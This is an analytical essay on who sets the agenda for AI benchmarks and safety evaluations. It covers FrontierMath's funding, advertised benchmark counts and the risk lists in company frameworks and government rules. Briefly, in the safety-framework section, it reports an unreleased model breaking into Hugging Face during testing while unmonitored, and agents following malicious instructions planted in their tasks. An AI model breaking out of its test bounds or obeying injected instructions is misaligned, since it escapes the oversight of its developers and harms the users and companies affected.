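*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes how a chair could change a board's conclusion by choosing its questions. A central bank's board is about to vote on whether prices will rise, and the chair knows that most members think they won't. The chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would bring inflation. Different majorities say yes to each, and together their answers imply that prices will rise. The chair may sincerely expect inflation or may just want higher interest rates. Dietrich studies only the opportunity for such manipulation and doesn't assume a motive.

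Dietrich then asks which voting rules would remove that opportunity, and distinguishes three levels of protection. The basic level requires a question that appears on two agendas to get the same answer on both. For this to happen, the group's answer to each question must depend only on what members think about that question, and the answers must stay compatible when the chair adds more questions.

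For some agendas, such as ranking three or more options, the only rule that gives basic protection and also respects complete agreement is dictatorship, in which one fixed member always decides. This result does not apply to the safety panel's three questions. The panel could answer yes only when all three experts do, and it would then answer no to every question in the table, whichever ones the chair asked. But those answers would imply that there is neither a dangerous capability nor weak safeguards, although each expert believes there is at least one of the two.

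Dietrich's "focal" protection addresses this failure by requiring that a change of agenda never reverse a view that every member holds, even if the view only follows from their answers. A rule can meet this requirement without a dictator. But if it must also give basic protection, dictatorship is again the only option for almost any agenda with more than two questions, including the safety panel's. Full protection covers everything that the answers imply, whether or not everyone agrees with it. With more than one question, the only rules that provide it are dictatorship and rules that give the same verdict whatever the members think.

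The main exception is what Dietrich calls a nested agenda, in which the questions are thresholds on a single scale. Suppose three experts put a model's time horizon, the measure that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5, 20 and 200 hours. A majority will say that it is at least 10 hours but not at least 50. The majority always agrees with the middle expert, so the chair can add or remove thresholds without changing any other answer, and the result keeps any view that all the experts share.

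Even this protection works only if the chair sticks to threshold questions. The two answers together imply a time horizon between 10 and 50 hours. But if the chair asks directly whether it lies in that range, two of the three experts say no, because one thinks it is shorter and the other longer. A panel that answers every threshold question consistently may still be using the wrong scale, because a time horizon does not measure whether the safeguards would fail.

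The agenda also loses its influence over majority votes when the experts agree on every question, or when the answer to one question implies nothing about the answer to another. Dietrich assumes that each expert's opinion stays the same whatever the chair asks. In practice, the wording of a question can change the answer, as it sometimes does with forecasts, which gives the chair another way to influence the result.

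### Missing tests

If nobody tests a model for a particular danger, that danger can remain as likely as before, even as the model passes more tests for other things. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models have some dangerous capability, so an untested model has a 10% chance of having it. A test for that capability flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, so 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. A model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3%, while a model that fails has a 64% chance.

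Now suppose the developer instead runs a mathematics test that 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones pass. Of the 900 models that pass, 90 are dangerous, so the risk is still 10%. More unrelated tests wouldn't change this, because passing a test lowers the risk only to the extent that safe models pass it more often than dangerous ones, and both pass an unrelated test equally often.

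Most real tests fall between perfectly targeted and completely unrelated. If ten tests each pass 90% of safe models and 85% of dangerous ones, with independent errors, a model that passes all ten still has about a 5.9% chance of being dangerous. That is more than twice the 2.3% chance after passing the one good test. Repeating the good test helps only if it can catch dangerous models it missed the first time. If its errors are independent, a second pass lowers the risk to about 0.5%, but if it always misses the same dangerous models, the risk stays at 2.3%. Whether a better test is worth its cost also depends on how the result would change what people do.

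These figures hold only if the choice of tests is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, and it may not be. Suppose developers skip the relevant test for half of the dangerous models, because they suspect what it would show, but for only a tenth of the safe ones. That leaves 50 dangerous models and 90 safe ones untested, so an untested model has about a 36% chance of being dangerous. If developers skip the test equally often for safe and dangerous models, perhaps because it is expensive, the chance remains 10%. The published results would look the same in both cases, so readers need to know why the test is missing to judge the risk.

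## Who chooses the benchmarks that define AI progress

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a blog post with a table of benchmark scores, and many reporters and customers check nothing else. The company chooses which scores to include, but it seldom wrote all the tests, so the people who wrote or paid for them also help decide what counts as progress.

### What developers advertise

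Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models during 2025. Seven of the developers are Western, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four are Chinese. For 27 models the announcement mentioned no benchmark at all. The other 112 produced a list of 231 benchmarks, which the researchers published as a dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25. They also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked:

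| Authors' employer | All 231 benchmarks | Published in 2025 | Published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% | 64.5% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% | 27.9% |
| Non-profit | 10.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These percentages count authors, so a benchmark with a hundred authors counts a hundred times as much as one with a single author. Even so, industry's share is clearly higher among the newest benchmarks. Developers also increasingly report their models' results on benchmarks that they wholly or partly created. Of the 36 such benchmarks, 19 date from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made.

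The supply of benchmarks was already concentrated in 2021, when Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues published *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of the datasets used in machine-learning papers over the previous few years. Researchers working on the same kind of task were converging on fewer datasets, and datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues counted uses in research papers, while Baack and colleagues counted mentions in company announcements, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend. But they suggest that universities had more influence over the tests researchers used than they now have over the tests companies advertise.

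The developers in the 2025 data agreed little on which benchmarks to use. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared with a single model. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

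Mathematics has by far the most weight. By the researchers' count, ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks test it and three test coding. (The 41.7% they report for mathematics is its share of the 24 skill labels they gave those benchmarks.) The ten include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, although the researchers' own breakdown of it shows only chemistry, physics and biology. Law accounts for just 7.3% of the questions in the five leading tests of general knowledge, and art and design for 3.1%.

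This could happen without anyone using agenda power. Mathematics competitions produce new questions every year, with answers that a computer can mark, while a good test of legal advice needs lawyers to write it and perhaps to grade it. The emphasis also shifted over 2025, as developers' announcements featured mathematics and coding less often and tests of AI agents more often. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, in which a model must find and carry out the steps towards a goal, were published that year.

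Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in their collection for bias or for resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. But they deliberately excluded model cards, the technical documents in which developers report most of their safety results. Their finding shows what companies advertise, so a company that left prompt injection out of its announcement may well have tested for it. The omission still matters to customers who read only the announcement, because they see mathematics scores but have to look elsewhere for safety results.

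### Who paid for FrontierMath

Adding an existing benchmark to a table costs a company almost nothing, but writing a hard one is expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why with a simple model. A question distinguishes between leading AI models only if its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do. As models improve, the question becomes too easy, and only a shrinking group of experts can write a replacement. Everyone can use the results, so whoever pays for the benchmark receives only a fraction, α, of its value. If a benchmark would be worth $10 million in total to its users and α is 0.1, its funder has no commercial reason to spend more than $1 million.

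They used pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation, and found that the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that suitable experts are scarce, but it doesn't measure how much anyone underinvests. If the model is right, a developer that can use the questions on its own systems has more reason to pay for them than most.

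Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, needed such a sponsor for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, later estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI.

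OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch was to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only in time for 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but the sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

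More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to FrontierMath under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems even by email. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians had never learned who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, and Fortune (2025) reported the exchange. Besiroglu said that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from naming its funder, and that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

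In a formal statement a few days later, Epoch acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it didn't name the company, and that it had told only some of them.

Epoch's holdout set caused more confusion. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The formal statement then revealed that OpenAI would also own the 50 holdout problems and would see the questions, though not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this ruled out the test people wanted, one using problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

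OpenAI exercised agenda power by funding the creation of 300 advanced mathematics problems. Neither Epoch nor the contractor suggested that OpenAI had chosen or rejected individual problems. OpenAI had clearer control over who could see them and when the public would learn of its role. It could test new versions of its models on the problems whenever it liked, while its competitors depended on Epoch to test theirs. Secrecy about OpenAI's role may also have affected the questions, since some commenters thought that certain mathematicians would have refused to write them if they had known they were for OpenAI.

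Epoch promised to tell future contributors who was paying and who would have access to their work. It has also changed how it pays for benchmarks. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and commits Epoch to selling any buyer access to its answer-checking programs on the same terms. When the full version launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch is the sole owner, and three mathematicians review the problems that others propose.

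The new benchmark would also have gaps whoever funded it, because a computer must be able to check every answer. The problems therefore lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch acknowledges that the benchmark must leave out very many important questions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another benchmark in September. Epoch asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick his favourites from 652 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and he chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four models tested solved none. One person's taste determined the questions, but Epoch named him and published the list and the code, so anyone who disagrees with his choices can rerun the test with a different selection.

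The original FrontierMath has changed less. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems because of errors. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Sellers that write tests, and a developer that retired one

Companies can also gain influence by publishing a benchmark under their own name. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. The benchmark grades an AI's changes to a software project by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Cognition now helps define what counts as good work in a market where it sells, though the standard it chose is sensible. Code can pass every automated check and still be too badly organised for any maintainer to want it, and Cognition's customers presumably care about this too.

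Esposito and Zhang extend their model to this situation. A question's weight in a benchmark equals its starting weight plus λ × *e* × *a*, where *e* is the effort a company puts into influencing the benchmark, *a* indicates whether the question suits that company's products, and λ measures how easily outsiders can sway the design. Weights can also be one or zero, which amounts to including a question or leaving it out. If λ is zero, lobbying has no effect. The incentive to interfere grows with λ and with the rewards for a good score. When a company writes the benchmark itself, λ is presumably as high as it can be.

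This identifies only a motive. One check would be to compare how Cognition's products score on FrontierCode with how they score on coding benchmarks that other people wrote. An unexplained advantage on FrontierCode would be a reason to look at how Cognition chose the tasks.

Cognition also can't make anyone else use its benchmark. Anthropic chose to use it in November, when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. A seller's test can spread quickly if it gives another company a result worth advertising.

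Developers can also withdraw benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a more carefully checked version of an academic benchmark, and it became the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 data and the fourth most popular for models whose weights are not public. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

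Both are good reasons to stop using a benchmark, and outsiders can check them, but developers apply them unevenly. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in announcements came after the criticism. Epoch found errors in an even larger share of FrontierMath and repaired it. A company could decide whether to fix, drop or keep using a faulty benchmark based on how well its next model is likely to score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified. Other developers were still free to report scores on it after OpenAI's announcement.

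### Harm without a culprit

FrontierMath had a contract, a sponsor and a date on which the sponsor allowed disclosure, but most gaps in what benchmarks measure have no such history. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice to these gaps.

Suppose a university group writes a good test of legal advice in Swahili. Developers don't advertise their scores on it because customers compare models on the tests that competitors use. A journal's reviewers ask the group for results on an established benchmark, so that readers can compare them with earlier work. The group therefore proposes an English project in its next grant application and stops working on the Swahili test. Nobody has rejected the test, but developers have little reason to improve their models' Swahili.

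Branford and Kraft describe a similar effect on training data. Collecting and cleaning data costs money. If most questions in popular benchmarks are about Western facts, then data about other regions won't raise a model's score, and a developer with a limited budget will leave it out. As evidence that benchmarks are skewed, they cite an analysis Kraft co-wrote of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places.

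Branford and Kraft connect these effects to four of Young's five forms of oppression. Many researchers work to raise scores, but mainly the companies that can afford to build products profit from the improvements (exploitation). Laboratories without enough computing power can't compete at all (marginalisation), and others can compete but have no say in the rules (powerlessness). The standards of one culture come to look like neutral facts (cultural imperialism). "Oppression" is a strong word for the frustration well-paid researchers feel about leaderboards. It fits better when people get a worse product because benchmarks don't test their language or group, although Branford and Kraft support that link mostly by reasoning and do not measure it.

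An investigator looking for agenda power would find nobody who kept the Swahili test out of the announcements. Someone following Young would ask instead whether the same thing would have happened with different people in the same jobs. If so, replacing them won't help, and the remedy has to change what funders, reviewers and customers reward. The prominence of mathematics looks like this kind of problem, because any developer would find competition questions cheap and convenient. The secrecy about FrontierMath looks different, since OpenAI could have given its permission in November. Debnam's distinction between the mobilization of bias and covert control separates the two cases.

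Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking using the philosopher Maeve McKeown's three kinds of structural injustice. Structural injustice is "pure" if nobody in particular could prevent it, "avoidable" if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and "deliberate" if they keep it going for their own gain. Branford and Kraft place benchmarking in the avoidable category because the large companies did not set up the system to cause harm but could change it.

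Whether they are right depends on the change. Any developer could move a prompt-injection score from its model card to its announcement tomorrow. Making Swahili law a standard test is harder, because one company's score means little until its competitors publish theirs. This charge is also weaker than a charge of agenda power, because it holds a company responsible for failing to add a question even if the company never kept one out. Lukes went almost as far in his drug company example.

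### The case for shared benchmarks

A defender of the present system can point out that comparison requires common questions. If one developer reports a mathematics score and another reports a coding score, a customer can't tell which model is better. Common tests also help outsiders. A small laboratory with a cheaper method can show that the method works by matching a large company's score on a test both accept, without needing the company's permission.

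Branford and Kraft accept much of this. They describe benchmarks as devices for coordinating research and agree that science will always need some shared standards. They want a wider range of people to debate those standards, and they want tests tied to particular places and uses. But the more closely a test fits one setting, the less it shows about how models compare elsewhere. Baack and colleagues, by contrast, worry that developers already share too few tests for anyone to compare their models properly.

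That lack of agreement is the best evidence that nobody controls the whole agenda. 63.2% of the benchmarks are each used by only one developer, which would be unlikely if one company were in control. The most popular benchmark is a school exam that no AI company writes. Western and Chinese developers also have different priorities. MMMU, which tests whether models can answer college-level questions that include images, ranks second among the Western developers and thirtieth among the Chinese ones.

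This argument counts against the idea of a single gatekeeper, but a company can still benefit from controlling its own table. With hundreds of benchmarks to choose from, it can present the ones on which its model does well, and readers will often find no competitor's scores to compare. Developers choosing independently can also all leave out the same thing. The 11 developers drew up their own lists, and none advertised a score for resistance to prompt injection.

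## Who decides which risks safety evaluations test

The safety tests that developers run but seldom advertise depend largely on their frontier AI safety frameworks. The most important part of a framework is its list of risks. Governments keep lists of risks too, and some now have legal force.

### How a risk gets onto a list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an unusually clear rule for this. OpenAI makes a risk a "Tracked Category" if it meets five criteria:

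- Plausible: somebody can describe how advanced AI would lead to the harm.
- Measurable: a test of the model's abilities can closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

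The companion chatbot whose users withdraw from other people would probably fail the criteria. Researchers can explain how the harm would happen and might well be able to measure it, but it builds up over months, and the company could change the product once it noticed. This is an example of the mobilization of bias, because the criteria would exclude attachment without anyone having to argue against testing for it.

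Once a risk is on the list, OpenAI's staff must write a threat model, which describes how the harm could come about, and an internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. The staff also develop or adopt tests, and every model the framework covers undergoes the automated ones before release. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership can overrule it, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

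In August 2026 this procedure led OpenAI to restrict its own model development, a response that a risk without a threshold could not have triggered. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

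But putting a risk on the list doesn't guarantee protection against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI told Constantin that the team remains (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

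The requirement that a risk be measurable can also keep it untracked, because the company won't track it without a good test and nobody builds the test until the company tracks it. To address this, OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for risks that don't yet qualify but that it promises to keep working on. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It put persuasion, which it had also been tracking, on neither list.

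### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI called a beta, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and the model's autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards.

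OpenAI then stopped tracking persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. The framework adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It cites the definition of severe harm but doesn't show how persuasion falls short of it.

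There is a reasonable argument for this. An influence campaign may involve thousands of accounts, and how well a model argues in a single conversation is weak evidence of whether such a campaign would work. Monitoring can catch the accounts acting together. But it starts only after release, and OpenAI can monitor only its own service. Monitoring also sets no threshold above which a model is too persuasive to release with ordinary safeguards.

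Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall to see the framework updated but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular use.

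Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe harm. The company told Axios that it had built new evaluations for the risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In one design, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, or talk to a model with that instruction. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour.

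Flynn and colleagues say the listing built on research the company had already done, so tests can help get a risk listed as well as follow from a listing. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory. The earlier warning levels it added in April 2026 covered weapons and the risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company presented as an explanation of how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It names four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines tiers of increasingly dangerous models for each risk except manipulation, which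 OpenAI left out because it considers the area too new and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The first of those reasons is weak. OpenAI had published persuasion grades for its models since 2024, and its system cards had compared the models' arguments with those of people on a Reddit debating forum. OpenAI also published its tiers for loss of control, even though most of them are exploratory too. The second reason deserves an answer from critics.

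This case has two of the four kinds of evidence for agenda power, because OpenAI dropped a question it used to ask and a comparable company began to ask it. Cost doesn't explain the change well, since OpenAI already had tests. A defensible priority might explain it, but OpenAI published its five criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the criteria first. It also put five other capabilities that failed the criteria on its research list, while leaving its continuing study of persuasion outside the framework. This evidence shows that OpenAI used its control of the list. Showing that it did so to avoid an awkward result would take internal documents or testimony.

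Manipulation appears on a current OpenAI list of risks only because of outside rules. OpenAI's own framework, in the April 2025 version that the company was still applying to Astra in September 2026, leaves out persuasion. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, so this may change.

### Five companies, similar lists

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance; Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers everything in one document. In 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework, which covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

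| Company | Document | Main risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as announced in December 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation, without tiers; loss of control |
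| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

Discrimination, job losses and emotional dependence are missing from every row. The five companies' agreement isn't independent, because they read each other's work. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's earlier framework for its five criteria, and Google DeepMind cites frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic.

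Employees decide what goes on these lists. Google DeepMind says it draws on its own risk taxonomies and experts as well as outside research, and may involve outsiders where appropriate. A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework doesn't specify when outside experts would take part or what they would see. The reviewer also wants the company to justify its thresholds better, and points out that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release.

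Outside assessors don't necessarily correct this. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They propose that auditors cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. An auditor who followed the proposal would therefore have to ask about the companion chatbot.

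### Two governments rewrite an institute's remit

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new criminal misuse team, which the institute would run jointly with the Home Office.

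When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms like bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. It later dropped the question of bias, said so openly and named the minister responsible, which is about as clear as evidence of agenda power gets. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, so the lack of a method can't explain the decision. The government said it wanted the institute to spend its time on security. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also maintained that the institute's work wouldn't change.

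He was partly right, but the institute continued some work on social harms after changing its name. In 2025 researchers at the institute and several universities measured how well 19 language models could shift the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. The study is also evidence against OpenAI's claim that manipulation is too new to measure, although measuring a change of opinion in an experiment is easier than predicting the result of a campaign.

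The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission included evaluating "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and comparing American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It also told CAISI's parent agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

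That September, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models on performance, cost, security and political content. On average, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

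The security finding matters to any buyer, whoever asked for it. The finding about narratives depends more on the choice of question. CAISI gave all the models the same items, but those items could reveal only one government's influence. It did not include a matching test for claims favoured by the American government, which might have ranked the models differently. The instructions were in a public plan, so there is no need to guess at hidden motives, and an elected government is entitled to set an agency's priorities. The weakness is in presenting the result as a general comparison of models.

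### China's bank of questions

China goes beyond naming topics and sets a number of questions. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks for generative AI services in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
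| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 |

Each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130, so a developer can distribute the other 870 as it likes. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. There are also two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second covers subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and stops a developer from passing by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

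The state therefore names the topics, but the company writes the questions and can obey the rule with easy ones, so a count of 2,000 doesn't guarantee a rigorous test. The rule has one clear advantage over a voluntary framework, which is that a developer can't quietly drop discrimination as a topic, because an official can count the questions.

The list reflects the government's concerns. It has no category for suppressing accurate criticism of the state, and an answer that passes this test could fail CAISI's. It also has no categories for chemical and biological weapons or loss of control. The drafters knew of these dangers, because the 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make such weapons, but it sets no quota of questions for them. Some of these dangers would be hard to test with a bank of written questions. Help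 with weapons is easier to test this way, and developers elsewhere do so partly by asking models for dangerous information. A comparison with other countries is good evidence that the Chinese state chose its priorities, although it can't show who argued for what during the drafting.

### How the EU arrived at four risks

The EU documented the drafting of its Code of Practice, which explains how model providers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess "systemic" risks. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

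The first draft, in November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, still included discrimination. The third, in March 2025, required every signatory to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that providers might consider.

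Members of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act protested that the draft made assessing such risks voluntary. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information. Companies mostly complained that the Code required more than the law did.

The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the four risks and somewhat strengthened the requirements for other risks. Developers that sign it must now consider possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must assess any they identify as systemic. For discrimination, this duty is still weaker than the one in the first draft, because the developer first judges whether discrimination by its own model is serious enough to need a full assessment.

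The Code's drafts show that the drafters dropped a question about discrimination and that people asked them to restore it. Cost and lack of method are poor explanations for the omission, because tests for bias are plentiful and usually cheap. The best defence is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. That definition predates the Code, so nobody wrote it to answer the critics. But the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models may pose, so the drafters could have decided either way.

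Providers could try to influence that decision in their separate workshops, and leaving discrimination out saves them work. Neither fact shows that providers caused the change. Finding out would require comparing what they asked for in the workshops with what the chairs changed afterwards.

A list like this soon appears in companies' own documents. METR wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the third draft, and the framework's summary opens with the same four risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act's duties apply to both.

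Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to run its own evaluations matters most for which risks get tested. Until August, if a developer left out a test, usually nobody else had enough access to run it. Now the Commission can. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is an obvious place to start, because the Code calls for signatories to run state-of-the-art model evaluations for the systemic risks they identify, and OpenAI prefers to rely on monitoring. But the Commission needs staff who can do this work, and it will probably look first at the four risks the Code already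 lists.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

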